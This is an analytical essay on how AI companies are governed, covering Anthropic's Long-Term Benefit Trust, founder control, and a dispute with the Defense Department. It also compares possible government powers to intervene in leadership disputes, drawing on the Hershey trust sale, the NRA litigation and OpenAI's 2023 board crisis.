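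**Beneficiaries.** Anthropic's stated mission is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, but this does not let members of the public go to court to defend the trust. Anthropic described the trust in 2023 as a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law (quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Such a trust serves a purpose instead of named people, so somebody else has to enforce it. The trust agreement gives that role to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. In a dispute between the trust and the founders, the founders would have great influence over the company and could be among its largest stockholders. Anthropic could solve this by giving an independent person, such as a retired judge, the right to enforce the trust.

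**The securities regulator**, the SEC, can punish a company for misleading investors, and shareholders can sue over a false prospectus, so Anthropic has a strong legal reason to describe the trust accurately. A listed company must also normally report the departure of a chief executive or director within four business days. The founders and directors therefore could not keep a dispute secret for long, although staff and suppliers might have settled it before the report came out. The SEC does not judge whether a company's governance is good. Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

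Stock exchange rules help less than usual. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on Nasdaq because the trust elects most of its directors. Nasdaq lets such companies skip some requirements, including the one for a majority of independent directors.

**Attorneys general.** Attorneys general probably cannot supervise Anthropic as a charity, because it is a for-profit company. Willison (2026), a software developer, pointed out that it does not have to file the yearly public documents that a nonprofit does. An attorney general could supervise the trust if it were charitable, and benefiting humanity sounds like a charitable purpose. But the trustees must make sure that Anthropic combines its mission with the pursuit of profit, and a charitable trust cannot normally serve private investors as well.

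Anthropic has also put about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that will give money away. If the fund is a charity, a state may be able to supervise how it spends the money. That supervision would not give the state any influence over Anthropic's leaders, because the fund holds Class N shares, which have no general voting rights.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are in a much weaker position at Anthropic than at OpenAI. They could still use consumer protection law against Anthropic if it misled the public about safety, as California has done with OpenAI. But they have no special right to defend the trust, and no agreement with Anthropic like the ones they negotiated with OpenAI. In an emergency, the trustees and the directors they appointed are best placed to go to court for the trust.

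### Is the trust powerless?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that investors might be able to override the trust on terms the public could not see. A follow-up, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, examined charter documents from Delaware and found the voting thresholds for changing the trust. It found nothing worse, which it considered mildly good news, but maintained that the earlier concerns stood "in some form". Anthropic has never publicly shown that the trust can do something the company's stockholders strongly oppose.

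Defenders have compared the trust to an American president with a veto. Congress can override a veto, but the veto still matters because the large majorities needed are rare. The comparison works well when the trust faces scattered investors. It works less well when the trust faces the seven founders, who have stayed together since they left OpenAI in 2020 and vote as a single group, because a veto has no real force against opponents who already have a disciplined supermajority.

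The critics see an override as a flaw, but Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's because a large enough majority of investors can end the guardians' power. Whether someone wants a trust that is hard to overrule will depend on whether they worry more about commercial pressure on safety or about bad trustees. Anthropic's new rules are a compromise. Outside investors cannot overrule the trust by themselves, but people who work at the company may be able to.

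Anthropic responds to doubts about the trust by saying that its trustees have no financial stake and are independent enough to weigh the public's interests. Its prospectus also calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The company warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The stewardship argument is a reasonable defence of founder control against shareholders who want faster profits, but it does not help if the founders themselves put the mission at risk, which is when a trust is most useful.

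The trust's limited role raises another doubt. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring the company to defer to its board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, has a written power to halt a release. The trust's directors could dismiss a chief executive who released a model against their wishes, but that is a drastic way to settle a disagreement about one model. Judging by the trustees' backgrounds, thezvi sees the trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

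The trust has some power. If it keeps all four of its seats filled, its directors can dismiss a chief executive and refuse to propose a merger or a change to the charter. Those powers would be effective against outside investors, and against the founders if they were divided. They are weakest when the founders are united and their staff support them. OpenAI's leaders and staff defeated its board that way in 2023. The trust will become stronger as the founders leave, but by then Anthropic may already have made many of its most important safety decisions.

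The trustees could improve their position now without changing any rules. They could keep a list of candidates ready for empty board seats, hire their own lawyers, and publish the size of the majority needed to overrule them. Publishing it would also help the founders, because employees would be less likely to mistake a lawful vote for a coup.

### When the government is the opponent

Early in 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. A higher court could still reverse this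 trial court decision.

The dispute was about the use of Anthropic's models, and nobody is known to have used it to try to replace the company's leaders. But it shows why a federal power to protect an AI company's governance could be dangerous. With that power, officials who had just punished Anthropic for its policies would have decided whether its board was working properly. They might have supported any director who wanted to accept the military's terms and justified this as protecting the company.

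A hostile government that wanted a different board would need to pressure or persuade only a few trustees, who could then replace four directors without shareholder approval. Two of the four trustees in October, Fontaine and Stubbs, work closely with the national security world. Their experience could help them recognize a weak security claim, but their connections would also make them easier for officials to reach. Anthropic could limit this risk by requiring trustees to tell one another, and later the public, about any government contact over the choice of directors.

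Anthropic was able to defeat the Defense Department in court because the department had made a formal decision that a judge could strike down. If officials phoned a trustee privately instead, there might be nothing for a judge to review.

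## Proposed powers to intervene, and their limits

Lawmakers who wanted to protect AI companies' governance in a leadership dispute could choose among six kinds of powers, though giving officials new powers carries risk. Most of the six already exist in other fields.

| Power | Who would hold it | Trigger | What it would protect | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of a leader's removal | An attorney general or AI regulator | A plan to dismiss the chief executive or a director | An official's chance to speak before others settle the dispute | OpenAI's 21-day rule is similar but covers only structural changes |
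| Short freeze on structural changes | A judge, or nobody if it starts automatically | A contested dismissal | Voting rights, the charter and the company's ownership | Waiting periods for large US mergers |
| Court-appointed monitor or director | A judge | Signs of serious mismanagement, or a deadlocked board | Honest information and proper votes | The Dutch Enterprise Chamber; Delaware, for deadlocks |
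| Approval and removal of senior managers | A specialist regulator | Each senior appointment, or serious misconduct | The public, from unfit managers | Banking |
| Government veto share | A minister or president | Any decision listed in the company's charter | Whatever the state puts on the list | British defence companies; US Steel |
| Wider rights to sue | Donors, employees or small shareholders | An alleged breach of the company's rules or purpose | The purpose, when officials do nothing | Donor suits in many US states |

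### How each power would work

A notice rule would be the mildest power, because the official could comment on a dismissal but not block it. However, three weeks' notice would leave an accused chief executive in charge of the staff and the records for that time, and the news would probably leak. Confidential notice of a day or two would avoid most of these problems.

For perhaps 30 days, a freeze would stop a company from selling itself, issuing new voting shares, changing its charter or transferring its technology. It would work best if it started automatically, like the waiting period for large mergers in the United States. Companies planning one have to notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, and no official has to persuade a judge first. An ordinary definition of structural change would not cover a replacement of the board like OpenAI's in 2023, so a law could make any director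 appointed during the freeze temporary. At a nonprofit whose directors choose their own successors, the law would also have to let the outgoing directors choose the permanent ones, or the temporary directors could make themselves permanent.

A court-appointed director can vote on a company's decisions, whereas a monitor only watches the company and reports to a judge. Delaware's Court of Chancery can appoint a custodian when a company's directors are deadlocked or its shareholders cannot elect a board. OpenAI's board was not deadlocked in 2023, since four of its six directors agreed to remove the CEO, so lawmakers would have to add a new ground for appointing one in similar cases.

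Banking regulators have the widest powers over who runs a company. In Britain a bank needs regulators' approval to appoint a chief executive, though a stand-in can normally serve without it for 12 weeks after an unexpected departure. In the United States, a bank in financial trouble must notify its regulator at least 30 days before adding a director or senior executive, and the regulator can block the appointment. Federal regulators can also remove a bank's officers and ban them from the industry if they show three things: misconduct, such as a breach of fiduciary duty; harm to the bank or its depositors, or a gain for the officer; and either dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety. In urgent cases they can suspend an officer first, and the officer has ten days to ask a court to lift the suspension.

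Governments took these powers over banks because the public insures deposits and pays when banks collapse. The public could also bear the losses from an AI accident, so the comparison is partly apt. But bank regulators employ examiners who know each bank before anything goes wrong, and a bank cannot operate without a licence. AI developers have no such examiners or licences. Requiring approval would also end a developer's independence in the sense used here, because no chief executive could take office permanently without an outsider's consent.

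A government veto share is a kind of golden share that lets the state block specified decisions. Britain holds one in the defence company BAE Systems. That share protects rules that limit foreign shareholdings and require a British chief executive, but the board chooses who gets the job. The US government took a golden share with broader powers in US Steel in 2025, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company. The president can veto moving the headquarters or sending production abroad, and he appoints one of the independent directors. The charter gives these rights to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to the Treasury and Commerce departments.

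The last option is to let more people sue. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, counted almost half the states as letting donors enforce a charitable trust alongside the attorney general. Employees and small shareholders could receive similar rights. The risk, as Musk's suit against OpenAI illustrated, is that the person most willing to pay for a lawsuit may be a competitor. A law could exclude competitors or make plaintiffs ask a judge's permission first.

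### What AI laws already provide

None of the main AI laws appears to give an official a role in a leadership dispute. They regulate safety documents, incidents and models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged the first breach, accusing OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own plan required, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI answered that the plan's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

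SB 53 could still affect a leadership dispute indirectly. Directors who dismissed a chief executive for ignoring the safety plan could point to a legal duty, which would be easier to explain to staff than a loss of trust. But the company writes the plan and can change it. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law sets a "low" floor.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will also require safety plans and reports of serious incidents. Illinois has regulated AI in hiring and therapy, but no Illinois law appears to give officials a say in who runs a developer. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, fine its developer, and restrict or withdraw the model, but it cannot approve or remove the developer's leaders.

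The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, comes closer to governance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promise four layers of control: internal safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. It also does not set up a common government-appointed auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

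The board committee could be useful in a leadership dispute because its members would have evidence about safety from sources besides the chief executive, which OpenAI's directors lacked in 2023. But the reported terms don't protect committee members from removal by a new board or let an auditor warn anyone outside the company. Jensen Huang signed the accord for Nvidia, and nobody appears to have invoked it when he resigned six weeks later. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps", as IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports. If Congress does so, it could also require that committee members keep their seats for a fixed period after a chief executive is dismissed.

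### Hershey, 2002: an attorney general stops a sale

American attorneys general have intervened in disputes over charities that control businesses, and the sale of the Hershey chocolate company is the best-studied example. The founder, Milton Hershey, set up a charitable trust that pays for a boarding school for poor children. The trust owned roughly 30% of the company's shares and controlled more than 75% of the votes. Like the OpenAI Foundation, it controlled the business with a minority of the shares.

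On 25 July 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported that the trustees wanted to sell their controlling stake. They had most of their money in one company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had reportedly urged them months earlier to diversify. But people in Hershey feared losing jobs, and Fisher was running for governor. He opposed the sale, and on 23 August he asked a local court to block it while the judge considered whether it was proper. The judge held a hearing on 3 September and granted the order the next day, surprising many lawyers.

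The trustees appealed, but on 17 September, before the higher court ruled, they voted ten to seven to reject every offer, including one of $12.5 billion from Wrigley, the chewing-gum maker. The chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard. On 18 September the appeals court upheld the order by four votes to one, under a lenient test that required only that the judge had any apparently reasonable grounds for it.

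Klick and Sitkoff used the share price to estimate what this cost. Their method, an event study, compares a share's movement on a day of important news with the movement one would expect from the wider market. They first estimated how Hershey's shares normally moved:

expected Hershey return = λ + φ × market return

Here λ is a constant and φ measures how strongly the shares usually follow the market. They fitted both numbers to the 100 trading days before the news, using the S&P 500 index as the market. The difference between the actual and the expected return is the "abnormal" return, which they attributed to the news if it was too large to be chance. Their rounded results for the three main dates were:

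| Date | News | Actual return | Expected return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | The planned sale becomes public | +25.3% | −0.2% | +25.5% |
| 4 September | The judge blocks the sale | −4.1% | +0.6% | −4.7% |
| 18 September | Investors learn that the trustees have given up | −11.9% | −0.2% | −11.8% |

A study of one company can mistake the normal swings of a volatile share for a reaction to news. To check for this, Klick and Sitkoff ran the same calculation on 600 randomly chosen days from the years around the sale. The July and 18 September movements still stood out clearly, but a movement as large as the one on 4 September could have arisen by chance about 9% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. Three competitors' shares also rose unusually on 25 July. Adjusting for this reduced Hershey's abnormal gain to 22.6%, which is still very large.

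Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder value, of which the trust lost about $850 million. But they multiplied the 25.5% gain by the company's value after the shares had jumped, so these dollar figures look too high. Using the value before the jump gives a total loss of about $2.2 billion. The trust's share is nearly $700 million, which is still a large loss for a school with 1,700 pupils.

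The share price cannot measure what Fisher said he was protecting. Hershey's former chief executive, Richard Zimmerman, testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and might close the main factory. Part of the gain investors expected may have been money the company would otherwise have paid to workers. Klick and Sitkoff reply that the trust alone lost about $62,000 for each of the company's employees, which would have been an expensive way to protect their jobs. The trustees also had a strong argument that the trust existed for the school and not for the town, because its founding document named only the school as a beneficiary and gave the trustees full power over investments.

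Fisher therefore kept the charity in control of the company by overriding the trustees, who were entitled to give up that control. An attorney general who blocked a sale of OpenAI would have a better case, because the charity's control is part of how OpenAI promised to pursue its mission, whereas selling chocolate was only the Hershey trust's source of income. But Fisher's case shows how easily an official can treat a charity's control of a local employer as valuable in itself, whatever the charity's purpose.

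After the temporary court order, Pennsylvania passed a law that permanently limits what trustees can decide. Since November 2002, a charitable trust that holds a controlling stake in a listed company, given by the trust's founder, must notify the attorney general and the company's Pennsylvania employees before selling the stake. If the attorney general objects, the trustees must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale is necessary.

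### The National Rifle Association: a judge refuses a monitor

The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, is a New York nonprofit. In 2020 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, sued it and its longtime chief executive, Wayne LaPierre, over millions of dollars in personal spending. She first asked the court to dissolve the organisation. Judge Joel Cohen ruled in 2022 that the allegations did not justify a "corporate death penalty".

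LaPierre resigned in January 2024, just before the trial. A jury then found him liable for $5.4 million, part of which he had already repaid. James asked Cohen to bar LaPierre from returning and to appoint an independent monitor, who would have reported to the court and to her office on the NRA's finances. On 29 July 2024 Cohen banned LaPierre from paid positions at the NRA for ten years but refused to appoint a monitor.

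The judge gave a practical and a constitutional reason for declining to appoint a monitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge declines to appoint monitor for NRA* (2024). A monitor would be "time-consuming, disruptive" and expensive, with no matching benefit, and he worried about "speech-chilling government intrusion" on an advocacy group. He saw no such constitutional problem with the ban, because serving as an officer of a New York nonprofit is a privilege and not a right. An expert witness for the state had warned that the NRA could relapse without a monitor, and several LaPierre loyalists remained in senior positions.

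Elizabeth Schmidt, who studies nonprofit accountability at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, thought a court-appointed monitor for the NRA could have been reasonable but accepted that it might have rallied members to the group's defence. She said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *NRA Legal Judgment Bans LaPierre From Working There for a Decade* (2024) that courts very rarely appoint monitors for nonprofits, partly because the threat of a lawsuit usually makes the organisations fix their problems.

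James and the NRA then negotiated for months over reforms before Cohen settled the details, The Trace (2024) reported. His final judgment of December 2024 required a court-approved consultant to advise on compliance, changes to board elections, and the exclusion of anyone who had sat on the audit committee between 2014 and 2022, according to ABA Journal's *NRA must hire court-approved compliance consultant*. These terms are protective in the sense used here because they changed how the NRA supervises its leaders without choosing its next leader. The NRA's lawyers said it had proposed many of the terms itself.

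A court may sometimes have good reason to appoint a monitor at an AI developer, even though Cohen refused to appoint one at the NRA. By the time he ruled, the accused chief executive had left and the NRA said it would not rehire him, so a monitor had less to do. A judge would have a stronger reason to appoint one if the chief executive were still in charge and controlled the evidence about himself. Schmidt thinks a nonprofit should place a leader accused of serious wrongdoing on leave during an investigation. OpenAI and Nvidia both brought their chief executives back before their investigations ended.

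### Five days, six powers

The table shows how the six powers would have applied to the events at OpenAI from Friday 17 to Tuesday 21 November 2023 if lawmakers had already created all of them.

| Day | What happened | What an outsider could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Friday | The board dismisses Altman | Having had notice, an official asks the directors for their reasons and whether all of them knew of the vote. An automatic freeze begins. |
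| Saturday | Investors campaign for his return | The official writes to staff about the board's duties and proposes an independent inquiry. The freeze rules out a quick merger with Anthropic. |
| Sunday | Emmett Shear becomes interim chief executive; Microsoft offers Altman a job | A regulator accepts Shear as a stand-in. Nobody can block Microsoft's offer. |
| Monday | Almost all staff threaten to leave | The courts open, and someone with a right to sue asks for an order or a monitor. |
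| Tuesday | The directors agree to Altman's return and a new board | A regulator withholds approval of his return, or the holder of a veto share blocks the deal if the charter lists such decisions. |

Lawsuits and monitors would probably have come too late. Even with a state's resources behind him, Fisher waited 12 days for an order. The NRA case took about four years. Nexperia's directors obtained a suspension within a day, but they went to a specialist court with evidence they had already collected. Even if an American judge had issued a temporary order by Tuesday, the judge would have been new to the case and had little basis for doing more than preserving the company's assets.

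Bank-style approval and veto shares would be fast enough, but they would let an official decide whether Altman could come back, a decision the board was supposed to make. Notice and an automatic freeze are as fast and leave that decision with the directors. They would not have stopped the staff from leaving for Microsoft, though employees who knew that any new directors would be temporary might have had less reason to insist on settling everything that week.

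### Objections and replies

**Political capture.** Officials may use a power over companies for their own ends. Fisher ran television advertisements claiming to have saved more than 6,000 Hershey jobs, and both candidates for governor opposed the sale. Klick and Sitkoff think their results support a political explanation for poor supervision of charities, rather than the explanation that attorneys general lack money and staff. On the political explanation, supervising charities wins few votes unless a famous local institution is involved, and then what voters want may differ from the charity's purpose. An AI developer with thousands of well-paid local jobs would be such an institution.

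The usual safeguard is to make officials go through a court. That worked fairly well in New York, where Cohen refused James's two most drastic requests, but less well in Pennsylvania. There, Fisher got a temporary order without having to prove that the sale was improper, and the trustees gave up while it was in force. Because a temporary order may decide the outcome of a short dispute, the safeguard has to cover such orders too. A law could limit them to preserving assets and voting rights, and forbid judges to use them to reverse decisions that the board had the right to make.

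**Lack of expertise.** An attorney general's office may know little about AI models, and a confident mistake could do damage. Fisher's office told the appeals court that nothing suggested the share price would change if the sale did not happen, and Hershey's shares fell almost 12% nine days later. The trial judge had also doubted that an order would move the price much. But officials don't need to understand AI to check whether all the directors received notice of a meeting or whether someone changed the share terms without a vote. Lack of expertise is a much stronger objection to bank-style approval, because a regulator would have to judge whether a candidate was fit to run an AI laboratory, and few people agree on what that requires.

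Boards may stop taking responsibility if they expect officials to intervene. Directors who expect a rescue may prepare badly, and those who expect to be overruled may stop making hard decisions. The Hershey trustees were bitter because they believed Fisher's office had pressed them to diversify and then attacked them for trying. Under the 2002 law, their successors can avoid that treatment by never proposing a sale.

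A power that takes effect only when directors have done their own work would reduce this problem. For example, a freeze could apply only if the board had sent the official a written statement of its reasons. OpenAI's directors would then have had to write down their reasons before the dismissal, while they still had time to notice that they had no plan for explaining it to staff. Cohen took a similar approach with the NRA by ordering it to hire an adviser and leaving its board to run the organisation.

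Researchers and investors may avoid companies if officials can affect who leads them. Hershey's investors valued the company much more highly when they expected it to leave the trust's control, but they reacted less to Fisher's intervention. The shares lost an abnormal 4.7% on the day of the order and recovered 3% the next day, and the big fall came when the trustees gave up the sale. The NRA has lost more than 1.3 million members since 2018, but it is hard to separate the effect of the state's lawsuit from that of the scandal behind it. The lawsuit reportedly cost the NRA more than $180 million.

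The effect on AI developers depends heavily on which power officials hold. OpenAI accepted notice duties to two states and still expects to sell shares to the public. A regulator's veto over its chief executive would worry investors far more, because many of them are investing partly in Altman. Companies can also move their legal home, as Tesla did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024, so a strict state's rules may protect nobody. A federal rule would be harder to escape, but it would give the power to the government that punished Anthropic and pressed Nvidia.

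**Free association.** The US Constitution protects the right to organise around shared beliefs and to choose who speaks for the group. In 2000 the Supreme Court let the Boy Scouts exclude a gay assistant scoutmaster on this ground. An AI company would have a weaker claim because it mainly sells a product, but a nonprofit parent with a stated mission could argue that its choice of directors is part of its message. Cohen's concern about the NRA suggests that judges would take this argument seriously.

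Officials also face limits on punishing companies for their views. In May 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed a lawsuit in which the NRA accused a former New York official of pressing companies to cut ties with the group. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials may not use their power "selectively to punish or suppress" speech, according to Fortune (2024). The Court did not find that the official had broken the law. Under this principle, a notice rule that applied to every large developer would be easy to defend, but a power to suspend leaders whom an official considered reckless would be harder, especially if the official had criticised the company's politics.

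**Installing a favoured leader.** An official with the power to rescue a board can end up replacing its members. In November 2002 Fisher announced that ten Hershey trustees would leave and that four new members from central Pennsylvania would join the board. The judge had criticised the old board as too large and too distant, so there was a case for change. But those leaving included all seven trustees who had voted to continue the sale, which Fisher had gone to court to stop.

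The White House pressed Nvidia's board without any formal power, so refusing to create new powers would not prevent such pressure. Written rules might even help, if they banned officials from recommending candidates, required them to publish their contacts with directors, and ended every order after a fixed period. Such rules would bind an attorney general or a regulator more easily than a president, who can always phone directors. A veto share is the hardest power to make safe, because its holder can reject proposals until the board offers an acceptable one, without ever naming the person they want.
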